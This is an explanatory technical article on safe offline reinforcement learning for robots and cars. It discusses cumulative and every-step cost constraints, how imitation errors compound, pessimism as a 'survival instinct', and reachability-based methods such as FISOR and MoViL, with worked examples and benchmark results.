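In the bandit, a bad pull loses at most one unit of reward, and the agent can switch arms straight away. Some mistakes are harder to undo. Suppose an untried action would raise the return by 10 in nine of ten equally plausible environments and lower it by 50 in the tenth, where it damages the robot. The average effect is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so a Bayesian agent would take the action even if it learned nothing from the result. A fully pessimistic agent would avoid it because of the possible loss of 50.

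NEUBAY's memory also covers only the current episode. If the real environment is the one where the test does harm, the agent may repeat the test in every new episode, because its weights do not change. Ni and colleagues recommend the method for settings that permit adaptation at test time and suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

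## Why does matching the data not make every step safe?

A policy can imitate its data almost perfectly and still break a safety rule. The recorded behaviour may include violations. Even if it doesn't, a single action taken too late can put the agent in a state where no later action can prevent a violation. MOPO, PBRL and RORL offer less protection than imitation in one respect, because they don't limit how far the policy can depart from the recorded behaviour. Their objectives also contain no measure of harm.

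### Two kinds of safety requirement

Researchers usually express safety through a *cost* $c$, a second number that accompanies the reward at each step. It is zero while the agent keeps to the rules and positive when it breaks one, for example by touching an obstacle. A *cumulative cost constraint* limits the expected total over an episode:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \kappa$$

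A stricter *every-step constraint* requires $h(s_t) \le 0$ at every step $t$, where $h(s)$ is positive exactly when state $s$ breaks the rule. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call this kind hard and the first kind soft. All the earlier work they knew of on safe offline learning used soft constraints.

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost even if some episodes go badly wrong. If 99 episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 1,000, the average is 10, which satisfies a limit of 10. The limit does keep such episodes rare, since the average would exceed 10 if more than 1 per cent of episodes had a cost of 1,000 or more. It allows minor violations to be much more frequent. If each has a cost of 1, every episode could contain ten of them.

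Rare violations also add up over a long episode. Suppose the chance of a violation is 0.1 per cent at each of 1,000 independent steps. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If each violation adds 1 to the total, the expected total is 1, a tenth of the limit, but 63 per cent of episodes contain at least one violation. To keep 99 per cent of episodes free of violations, the chance of a violation at each step would have to be about one in 100,000.

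In principle, a cumulative cost limit of zero makes every step safe. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. Zheng and colleagues note that this is hard to apply, because a learned cost estimate is rarely exactly zero even for a safe policy. They also found that with some soft-constraint methods, choosing a small limit increased the final cost. Expected-cost limits are still common, and Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) again object, in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, that they bound the total without explicitly addressing violations at individual states.

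### Uncertainty is not danger

An uncertainty penalty is meant to be large where data are scarce. Whether the outcome is harmful makes no difference to it:

| | Often recorded | Rarely recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless action | Small penalty | Large penalty |
| Dangerous action | Small penalty | Large penalty |

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The shortcut crosses a busy road and earns 10. It appears 9,999 times in the data, and about 100 of those trips ended in a collision, which the reward does not penalise. The detour earns 8, never leads to a collision, and appears 99 times. PBRL's tabular formula gives penalties of $0.01\beta$ for the shortcut and $0.1\beta$ for the detour. With $\beta = 5$, the penalised values are 9.95 and 7.5, so pessimism increases the shortcut's lead from 2 to 2.45. Recording more shortcut trips at the same collision rate would shrink the shortcut's penalty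 further.

The designer could subtract something from the reward for each collision. Subtracting 100 per collision lowers the shortcut's value by 1 on average, to 9 before any uncertainty penalty, which still beats the detour's 8. Subtracting 300 lowers it to 7, so the detour is better. But the policy will still accept collisions wherever the reward is high enough to outweigh the deduction.

Some papers use "safe" to mean familiar, which blurs the distinction. In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Jiang and Tan write of "in-distribution (safe) regions". Their method, DASP, gives the policy a bonus for actions that probably lead to states common in the data, and they describe this as assessing safety. By this definition, the delivery robot's busy crossing would be one of the safest places in the data. In their main comparison, DASP averaged 89.0 on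 the 15 D4RL robot datasets and RORL averaged 85.7. These scores measure return, so they show that the bonus can improve performance but not that it prevents harm.

### What cloning does when the data contain violations

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces DSRL, a benchmark that adds a cost to each recorded step. Its 38 tasks use three simulators, SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym for robots and MetaDrive for road traffic. To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms with different cost limits, merged the trajectories and thinned out those with similar rewards and costs. The resulting datasets contain more than 75,000 trajectories and mix cautious and reckless behaviour.

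The benchmark reports a *normalised cost*, which is the average total cost per episode divided by the limit $\kappa$. A value above 1 means the policy exceeds the limit. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators, and each published figure is an average over three limits.

Liu and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on all the data and on only those trajectories whose total cost was within the limit:

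| Simulator | Tasks | Reward, all data | Cost, all data | Reward, safe-only | Cost, safe-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Cloning all the data exceeded the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. Its average of 3.03 in SafetyGymnasium corresponds to a total cost of about 104 per episode. Plain cloning uses neither rewards nor costs, so it also copies the violations in the data.

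Removing the high-cost trajectories helped a great deal. On one HalfCheetah running task, normalised cost fell from 13.1 to 0.54, while reward fell only from 0.97 to 0.88. In MetaDrive, however, average reward fell by more than half. Safe-only cloning also exceeded the cost limit on seven tasks, with a normalised cost of 3.38 on one, although the paper's text describes its costs as below the limit on every task.

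A trajectory counts as "safe" here if its total cost stays within the limit. With a limit of 80, a trajectory with a total cost of 79 is safe, so the cloned data can still contain many violations. A normalised cost of 0.75 would mean a total of 15 per episode with the lowest SafetyGymnasium limit and 60 with the highest.

Zheng and colleagues repeated plain cloning on 26 DSRL tasks with stricter cost limits of 10 in SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere. It exceeded the limit on all 26 tasks, with average normalised costs of 6.05 in SafetyGymnasium, 10.58 in BulletSafetyGym and 3.21 in MetaDrive.

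### How small deviations add up

Now suppose that the behaviour policy rarely or never breaks the rule. Let $P_\beta$ be the distribution of its trajectories over $H$ steps, $P_\pi$ the distribution for the learned policy, and $V$ the event that a trajectory contains a violation. By the definition of total variation distance,

$$P_\pi(V) \;\le\; P_\beta(V) + D_{TV}(P_\pi, P_\beta)$$

The learned policy's chance of a violation is at most the behaviour policy's rate plus the distance between the two policies' trajectory distributions. That distance can be large even if the policies nearly agree at each step.

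To see why, suppose that in every state the behaviour policy can visit, the two policies' action distributions are at most $\epsilon$ apart. Imagine running both from the same starting state with the same random events in the environment. Their random choices can be paired so that they pick the same action with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. While they have always agreed, they are in the same state, so the same argument applies at the next step. The chance that they separate at some point within $H$ steps is therefore at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^H$, which gives

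$$P_\pi(V) \;\le\; P_\beta(V) + 1-(1-\epsilon)^H \;\le\; P_\beta(V) + H\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon = 0.001$ and the behaviour policy never violates the rule, the first bound is about 1 per cent over 10 steps, 10 per cent over 100 and 63 per cent over 1,000. The true risk may be much lower, because a policy can leave the recorded path without doing harm.

The classic $H^2\epsilon$ bound on a clone's mistakes has a similar derivation. If the first mistake comes at step $t$, the clone may err at all of the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, counting step $t$. Since the first mistake occurs at any given step with probability at most $\epsilon$, the expected number of mistakes is at most

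$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

The chance of at least one violation can therefore grow in proportion to the episode's length. The number of violations, and with it the total cost, can grow with the square of that length.

These bounds suit policies that choose among a few actions or act at random. If two policies each output one exact motor torque, their total variation distance is 1 whenever the torques differ, so the bounds give no useful limit. The outcome then depends on whether the environment amplifies small errors. Suppose each action adds a new error of 1 millimetre to the robot's position and the dynamics multiply the existing error by 1.05 at each step. After 100 steps, the robot is 2.6 metres off course. If the dynamics multiply the existing error by 0.95 instead, the total never exceeds 20 millimetres.

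DSRL provides some evidence that longer tasks are harder to keep safe. SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym both include Circle tasks with almost identical definitions. Many methods stayed within the limits in BulletSafetyGym but not in SafetyGymnasium, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is SafetyGymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps. With safe-only cloning, the car's normalised cost was 0.84 in BulletSafetyGym and 1.38 and 3.38 in the two SafetyGymnasium versions. The simulators and cost limits also differ, so episode length may not explain the whole gap.

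*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that a policy may look safe over one or two steps but accumulate small problems that later become major failures. Penalising unfamiliar actions helps little once this has happened. Jiang and colleagues note that methods such as CQL and BEAR can prevent the first deviation but give the agent little guidance if it reaches an unfamiliar state anyway. PBRL has the same weakness, and RORL covers only unfamiliar states close to the data.

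The bound gives no useful guarantee for MOPO, PBRL or RORL, because none of them limits $\epsilon$. When MOPO learned to jump from recordings of running, its success depended on trajectories very different from the recorded ones.

### A car that can no longer stop

An agent can also be past saving before it has broken any rule. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

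$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

The drivers in the data always start braking 45 metres from the wall, so they stop with 5 metres to spare. A cloned policy brakes just as hard but starts 0.3 seconds late. In that time the car travels 6 metres, so it begins braking at 39 metres. Its speed at the wall is

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 39} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2 \text{ metres per second}$$

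The car hits the wall about 3.4 seconds after it starts braking. Until then it has touched nothing and full braking is the right action, but the collision is already certain.

The imitation error is small by most measures. If the policy makes ten decisions per second, only three differ from those of the drivers, so in a drive of 1,000 decisions it would agree with them 99.7 per cent of the time. The states are also similar. At 39 metres, the recorded drivers are travelling at 18.4 metres per second and the clone at 20, but any speed above 19.7 makes a crash unavoidable at that distance. Comparing the clone's actions or states with the data would show a slight difference, but not that this difference makes a crash unavoidable.

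Zheng and colleagues call a state *feasible* if some policy can avoid every future violation from it. The car's state is feasible at 45 metres but not at 39. Tao and colleagues call a state *potentially unsafe* if it is safe now but will inevitably become unsafe. They assume the violation follows within a fixed number of steps, so a planner that looks far enough ahead has a chance of avoiding such states. The car needs up to four seconds to stop, so a planner that looked only one second ahead could notice the danger too late.

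MOPO's rollouts on D4RL last at most five steps, or half a second at ten steps per second. A rollout that starts at 45 metres would end long before the crash, so the policy would have to learn about the danger from the value estimate at the rollout's final state. If the recorded drivers never crashed, that estimate may not reflect the crash at all. Reachability analysis is meant to find the feasible states in advance.

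### Can pessimism produce safe behaviour by itself?

There is good evidence that staying close to the data can sometimes produce safe behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on deliberately wrong rewards, and the resulting policies often performed well and avoided falls. They attribute this to a "survival instinct": a sufficiently pessimistic method favours policies that can remain within the data for a long time. If unsafe behaviour leads out of the data, pessimism discourages it even when the reward does not.

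They illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent must reach a key without touching lava. Of the 500 recorded episodes, 100 take the best route and 400 run into the lava, where the recording stops. Behaviour cloning copies the most common actions and fails. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, reaches the key even when every recorded reward is zero, random or the negative of the true one. It assigns the lowest possible value to whatever follows the end of a recording, so it favours routes whose recordings continue.

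The delivery robot had the opposite problem, because its collisions were part of a well-recorded route that continued to a reward. So whether pessimism discourages an accident can depend on whether the recording ends at the accident.

In theory, penalizing departures from the data also helps with the late-braking car. If the data contain no crashes and the penalty is large, the late position should receive a low value, because every path from it leads out of the data. The decision to delay braking should then receive a low value too. Behaviour cloning does not take into account where an action leads.

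#### The theorem and its conditions

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising the recorded reward without leaving the support of the data. This is because such an algorithm must do well under every reward function that agrees with the data, including one that heavily penalises anything outside the data.

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the agent has left the support by step $t$. What the theorem calls a safety guarantee has the form

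$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t p_t \le \iota$$

up to a constant, where $\iota$ shrinks with more data and more pessimism. This becomes a statement about real safety only under two further conditions. The data must cover only safe states, and some safe policy must be able to stay within them.

The discounting also weakens the guarantee over long episodes. Because $p_t$ never decreases, the inequality implies $p_T \le \iota/\gamma^T$. With $\iota = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the chance of having left the support is at most about 2.7 per cent by step 100 and 20 per cent by step 300. D4RL's robot episodes last up to 1,000 steps, but by step 500 the bound already exceeds 1 and so gives no information.

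The theory covers a version of MOPO, but only if the penalty outside the data is about as large as the highest possible value. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that penalty is around 100 for every unrecorded state-action pair. MOPO's actual penalty depends on predicted noise, which may be small far from the data. Li and colleagues did not test PBRL, RORL, or any model-based method, including MOPO.

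#### Training on wrong rewards

The experiments covered about 16,000 agents trained on D4RL, Meta-World (a set of robot-arm tasks) and DSRL. On D4RL and Meta-World, the recorded rewards were replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. In Hopper, a D4RL task, the true reward includes 1 point for each step the robot is upright, so a policy trained on the negative reward has an incentive to fall.

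The table gives average episode lengths, where 1,000 means that the robot never fell. It compares ATAC, the method with relative pessimism, with CQL.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, negative reward | CQL, zero reward | CQL, negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 22 | 93 | 714 | 959 | 42 | 6 |
| Hopper medium | 457 | 541 | 999.7 | 998 | 595 | 962 |
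| Hopper medium-replay | 197 | 345 | 905 | 910 | 25 | 154 |
| Walker2d random | 20 | 81 | 231 | 215 | 56 | 35 |
| Walker2d medium | 840 | 895 | 999.7 | 999.8 | 105 | 322 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 276 | 313 | 968 | 817 | 71 | 73 |

Without a useful reward, ATAC still kept the robots upright far longer than the recorded behaviour or cloning did. On Hopper's medium data, it scored higher with zero rewards (94.0) than with the true ones (84.8). This is strong evidence that pessimism can prevent failures that the reward does not penalise. The effect depends on the algorithm, though. CQL is also pessimistic, but robots trained with it on wrong rewards often fell sooner than the recorded robots.

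Even the best results in this table include falls. Each figure averages 500 test episodes, so an average of 999.7 means at least one episode ended early. Like Yu and colleagues with MOPO, Li and colleagues chose the settings by their simulator scores, separately for each dataset and reward.

Before training on wrong rewards, the researchers also deleted the final step of every fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data. The training procedure treats the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever, so if the falls had remained in the data, the agent would have been able to "stay within support by falling".

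The results were weaker where the data allowed many ways to survive. The medium-replay datasets contain more varied behaviour, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards generally scored below those trained with the true reward. On HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the policy does, algorithms trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. More varied data can therefore make a pessimistic method more dependent on a correct reward.

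#### Removing violations from the data

Li and colleagues tested safety directly on 16 DSRL datasets from SafetyGymnasium. They deleted every step with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI, another provably pessimistic algorithm, without giving either algorithm any information about safety. On the project's website, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, they recommend training on safe data alone where collecting unsafe data would be expensive, impossible or unethical.

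ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks and PSPI on six. The benchmark's best specialised method for each task, which had access to the costs, stayed within the limit on seven. Pessimism on filtered data was therefore competitive with methods designed for safety, at least when judged by cumulative cost.

None of these policies came close to satisfying an every-step constraint. A normalised cost of 1 equals a total cost of 34.29 per episode, so ATAC's lowest result, 0.51, is a total of about 17, even though its training data contained no violations. On the hardest Circle task, the total was about 204.

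One possible reason is that deleting a violation leaves the steps before it in the dataset. If a car crashes into a wall, for example, deleting the moment of impact still leaves the step where the car is 39 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. A method with a large enough penalty could learn that this step leads out of the data, but it would have to carry that information back through more than 30 steps. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest that better data filtering could improve them.

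### When is matching enough?

Imitation keeps an agent safe if three conditions hold, each harder to meet than it sounds: the behaviour policy never violates a safety constraint, the agent matches that policy almost exactly, and the environment stays the same.

The behaviour policy may be unsafe even if its dataset contains no violations. After 1,000 independent episodes without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per episode, at 95 per cent confidence. If the designer wants to keep the risk below 1 per cent in an episode of 1,000 steps, that leaves 0.7 per cent for imitation errors. The bound $H\epsilon$ then requires the two policies to differ by no more than seven in a million at each step. To confirm this by testing with the same confidence, the designer would need about 430,000 independent comparisons with no disagreements.

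If the environment changes so that its next-state probabilities differ by at most $\delta$ at each step, the same argument gives

$$P_\pi(V) \le P_\beta(V) + H(\epsilon + \delta)$$

where $P_\beta(V)$ is the behaviour policy's rate in the old environment. The extra term matters even when the imitation is perfect. Suppose rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared. It now needs 50 metres to stop. A policy that copies the drivers exactly still starts braking at 45 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 6 metres per second.

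## What can enforce a safety limit at every step when learning from a fixed dataset?

A policy keeps every step safe if it never enters a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Several recent methods use recorded data to estimate which states these are, then rule out or correct the actions that lead to them. If the estimates were exact, this would enforce the safety limit at every step. But the estimates come from neural networks trained on limited data, so the methods' safety proofs do not carry over to the trained policies. The experiments also mostly measure average cost per episode rather than safety at every step.

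### Limiting the expected total cost

Most earlier work on safe offline learning enforces a cumulative cost constraint. The usual technique puts a price $\lambda$ on cost and adjusts it during training:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi(s) - \kappa)\big]$$

Here $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the policy's expected future reward and cost, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The Lagrange multiplier rises while $V_c^\pi$ exceeds $\kappa$ and falls otherwise. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two value functions, the policy and the multiplier all depend on one another, so a small error in one can spread to the rest.

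CPQ (constraints penalized Q-learning) assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions as well as unsafe ones, and updates its reward values using only state-action pairs it classes as safe. COptiDICE optimises how often the policy visits each state-action pair while limiting the total cost of those visits. OGSRL, a method for medical treatment, adds a second constraint that keeps the policy's trajectories within the region the clinical records cover.

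Zheng and colleagues tested COptiDICE and CPQ on the same 26 DSRL tasks and under the same strict cost limits as plain cloning. COptiDICE stayed within the limit on only two tasks. CPQ did so on 13, including all nine driving tasks. But its normalised reward was negative on each of those nine, meaning that the policy earned less than the lowest-reward episode in the dataset.

A policy can meet such a limit and still break the rule in many episodes. The limit also gives no direct way to recognise a state like the car's, 39 metres from the wall, where it hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop.

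### The hazard value

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, identifies such states. It starts from the function $h(s)$ in the every-step constraint, which is positive when state $s$ breaks the rule. The *hazard value* is the highest $h$ that lies ahead if the agent follows the safest possible policy:

$$V_h(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The state is feasible if $V_h(s) \le 0$. If $V_h(s) > 0$, every policy eventually breaks the rule. Control theorists call the general approach Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

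For the car, let $h$ be minus the distance to the wall, so that it becomes positive if the car would have to travel beyond the wall. The safest policy is full braking, which takes $v^2/10$ metres from speed $v$. At distance $d$, the hazard value is therefore

$$V_h = \frac{v^2}{10} - d$$

At 20 metres per second with 45 metres left, this gives −5, because the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. At the same speed with 39 metres left, it gives +1, because the car needs one more metre to stop than it has. The current value of $h$ at that point is −39, which doesn't show that the car can no longer stop in time.

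Expected future cost is a less practical test because its learned estimate is rarely exactly zero, even for a safe policy. Hazard values can be negative in feasible states, which leaves some room for error. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the hazard value with a cost value on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, the average normalised reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and the policy exceeded the cost limit on two of them.

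Reachability can also handle a cumulative limit. *Budget-conditioned reachability* adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so a state is feasible if some policy can continue from it without exceeding that budget.

#### Learning the hazard value

The classical calculation covers the state space with a grid and uses known equations of motion. A grid with 50 points per dimension has 125,000 points in three dimensions and almost $10^{17}$ in ten. Learning methods instead train a network with an update that resembles Q-learning:

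$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}, \qquad V_h(s') = \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the hazard of a step would be the higher of the hazard now and the hazard to come, but this version has false solutions. For example, if $h$ never exceeds 25, a hazard value of 100 everywhere still satisfies $V_h = \max\{h, V_h\}$. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal et al., 2025) describes this problem for a version of the update with the signs reversed. A discount factor below 1 removes the false solutions, and repeated updates then converge to a single answer, which approaches the true hazard value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

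### FISOR: reward where it is safe, recovery elsewhere

FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline RL), the method of Zheng and colleagues, learns hazard values from a fixed dataset. The minimum over $a'$ would cause the same trouble as the maximum in Q-learning, because it would select unrecorded actions whose hazard the network underestimates. FISOR avoids this by training a separate network for $V_h(s)$ on recorded actions only, with the loss

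$$\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u > 0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(u>0)$ is 1 if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.9$, recorded actions whose hazard lies below $V_h$ count nine times as much as those above it, which pulls $V_h$ towards the safest recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V_h$ approaches the lowest hazard among them.

At 0.9, $V_h$ can remain well above that minimum. DSRL records only costs, so Zheng and colleagues set $h = -1$ for safe states and $h = 25$ for violations. Suppose that half of the recorded actions in some state have a hazard of −1 and the other half a hazard of 25. The loss is lowest at $V_h = 1.6$, so FISOR would class the state as infeasible even though half of the recorded actions are safe. For $V_h$ to be zero or less, about 74 per cent of the recorded actions would have to be safe. FISOR also trains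 two networks for $Q_h$ and uses the higher estimate, which makes it more cautious.

Once training has estimated the hazard values, FISOR gives the policy a different aim in each region. In feasible states it seeks reward, using only actions with $Q_h \le 0$. In infeasible states it ignores reward and reduces the expected violation. The solution is a weighted form of behaviour cloning, $\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\,w(s,a)$, where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and

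$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^{\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0\\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) > 0\\ e^{-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0 \end{cases}$$

The advantages $A_r$ and $A_h$ measure how far an action's reward value and hazard, respectively, are above those of the state. FISOR uses $\alpha_1 = 3$ and $\alpha_2 = 5$. Suppose a feasible state has three equally common recorded actions. The first has a reward advantage of 0.5 but a positive hazard, so its weight is zero. The other two have reward advantages of 0.2 and −0.1, and neither has a positive hazard, so the policy chooses them 71 and 29 per cent of the time.

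FISOR multiplies the weight by $\pi_\beta$, so it gives zero probability to any action that the behaviour policy never takes. MOPO, PBRL and RORL lack this constraint. If the hazard values are exact, FISOR also satisfies a safety constraint at every step when it starts from a feasible state, because an action with $Q_h \le 0$ leads to another feasible state, where the same rule applies.

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model that generates 16 candidate actions at each step. FISOR takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

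FISOR was the only method in the comparison whose average cost stayed within the limit on all 26 DSRL tasks. Zheng and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing safety, but the result is an average over 20 episodes for each of three training runs. The average cost rounded to zero on seven tasks, including one with a swimming robot where the normalised reward was −0.04. On the other 19, the policy broke the safety rule at least occasionally, and on one the average total cost was 8.9 per episode.

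On six SafetyGymnasium tasks, FISOR's average normalised cost was 0.53. It rose to 4.09 without the training on infeasible states, and to 2.27 with a simpler Gaussian policy in place of the diffusion model. The agents evidently do enter states that FISOR classes as infeasible, and need training in how to get out of them.

### How discounting hides a distant violation

The discount factor that makes hazard learning converge also shrinks warnings about the distant future. Take a state from which a violation in exactly $n$ steps is unavoidable, with $h = -1$ until then and $h = 25$ at the violation. One step before it, the update gives

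$$-(1-\gamma) + 25\gamma = 26\gamma - 1$$

Each earlier step multiplies the distance from −1 by $\gamma$ again, so the hazard value $n$ steps ahead is

$$V_h = 26\gamma^n - 1$$

Keswani and colleagues use these values of $h$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ in FOCAL, a successor to FISOR. With those settings:

| Steps until the violation | Hazard value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 2.5 |
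| 300 | 0.28 |
| 325 | −0.01 |
| 400 | −0.53 |

If the violation is more than about 324 steps away, the doomed state counts as feasible, even if the network fits the update perfectly. At 300 steps, an error of 0.3, only about 1 per cent of the range of $h$, would be enough to make the state count as feasible.

This hardly matters for the car, because 324 steps is over half a minute at ten decisions per second and the car hits the wall within four seconds. It does matter for a drone that is five minutes from its base with four minutes of battery left. The crash is 2,400 steps away, so the drone's hazard value is almost exactly −1, the value of a perfectly safe state.

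Setting $h$ to 25 at a violation helps, because with a value of 1 the hazard would drop below zero after only 69 steps. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would extend the limit to about 3,256 steps, but the network would have to preserve small differences accurately over thousands of updates.

### MoViL: removing doomed states one step at a time

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the discounted value with a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method, MoViL, starts from $K_0$, the set of states that do not break the rule now. Each further set keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead back into the previous set:

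$$K_{k+1} = \{s \in K_k : \text{some action } a \text{ leads to } K_k \text{ with probability } 1\}$$

A state in $K_k$ can therefore stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. The car at 39 metres can go on for more than three seconds without touching the wall, so it belongs to the early sets and, at ten steps per second, drops out at about the 35th. Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink towards exactly the states from which an agent can stay safe forever, which they call *viable*. The proof mainly requires that the dynamics vary continuously and that the possible actions form a closed and bounded set.

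To learn the sets from data, MoViL labels each recorded step 1 if it involved no violation and ended in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A network estimates the probability $p(s)$ that the behaviour policy's action in state $s$ would be labelled 1. The state stays in the set if this estimate is at least $p_{\min} = 0.1$. The labels are always 0 or 1, however many steps ahead the calculation looks, so the warning of a violation does not weaken when the violation is further ahead. MoViL also keeps any recorded state followed by $k$ safe steps in the data, whatever the network predicts.

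#### What the recovery theorem requires

Wang and Zhang prove a second theorem about the sets that MoViL learns, $\hat K_k$. Let $C$ be a set of safe states that the recorded behaviour covers well, in the sense that from every state in $C$, the behaviour policy stays in $C$ without a violation with probability at least $\alpha$. Suppose the classifier underestimates the label probability by at most $\varepsilon_-$ and overestimates it by at most $\varepsilon_+$. If transitions are deterministic and

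$$\varepsilon_+ < p_{\min} \le \alpha - \varepsilon_-$$

then $C \subseteq \hat K_k \subseteq K_k$ for every $k$. MoViL then keeps all the well-covered safe states and admits none from which a violation within $k$ steps is unavoidable.

With $p_{\min} = 0.1$, the condition holds if $\alpha = 0.25$ and both errors are at most 0.05. If the classifier could overestimate by 0.15, a state with no safe action might pass. The error bounds must hold at every state in the previous learned set, including states missing from the dataset, and nobody can check this from the data. MOPO's theorem has the same difficulty, because it needs an error estimate that is never too low.

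Whether outcomes are deterministic also matters. If every action in a state fails half the time, the probability of a positive label is 0.5, which is well above the threshold, so MoViL would keep the state even though no action there is reliably safe.

MoViL also has a limited horizon. In the benchmark experiments, it calculates at most 100 sets, and it stops earlier if the share of validation states that pass has almost stopped changing. The doomed drone would leave the exact sets only after 2,400 rounds, so MoViL could miss it too.

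#### From viable states to actions

After learning the sets, MoViL trains two networks to estimate the probability that a given action leads safely into the second-to-last estimated set, and uses the lower estimate. The policy is trained to imitate the highest-reward fifth of the low-cost trajectories. MoViL takes the policy's proposed action if the estimate is at least 0.99. Otherwise, it compares that action with nine random variations and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. MoViL does not check whether the chosen action is safe, and the theorem about the sets does not cover it.

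#### Accuracy and benchmark results

Wang and Zhang first tested the sets on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a round obstacle. The car's state has only three variables, so a grid calculation could provide the correct answer for comparison. FISOR and MoViL learned from the same 200,000 recorded steps, while a third method, FVI, used the known dynamics.

| Method | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe | Training time |
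|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

MoViL was more accurate overall, but FISOR's errors were all on the cautious side, as expected from a method that can require a large majority of actions to be safe. The test provides little evidence about distant violations. MoViL's sets were already over 99 per cent accurate on average after eight rounds, so most of the dangers lay only a few steps ahead.

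On 17 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10, MoViL stayed within the limit every time and had the lowest average cost of the seven methods compared. It averaged a normalised reward of 0.56 in BulletSafetyGym and 0.58 in MetaDrive, compared with 0.43 and 0.40 for FISOR. Cloning without the safety check earned more reward in BulletSafetyGym, but its cost came close to the limit. Always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost earned much less reward than the full method and had a higher cost, so checking the actions adds something that a cost estimate alone does not.

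### Safety filters and barrier functions

A safety filter can work with any policy. It checks each proposed action before the robot executes it and replaces any action that fails the check with the nearest one that passes. Many filters use a *control barrier function* $B(x)$, which is zero or positive in a region that the system should never leave.

Suppose the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, $f$ describes the motion without any action and $g$ the effect of the action. A system of this form is *control-affine*. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

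$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \kappa(B(x)) \ge 0$$

The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes. The function $\kappa$ increases with $B$ and is zero when $B$ is zero, so $B$ may fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero.

For the car, a suitable barrier is the hazard value with its sign reversed, $B = d - v^2/10$. If the acceleration is $a$, then $B$ changes at the rate $-v - va/5$. With $\kappa(B) = B$ and a speed of 20 metres per second, the condition becomes $-20 - 4a + B \ge 0$:

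| Distance to the wall | $B$ | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | 5 |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
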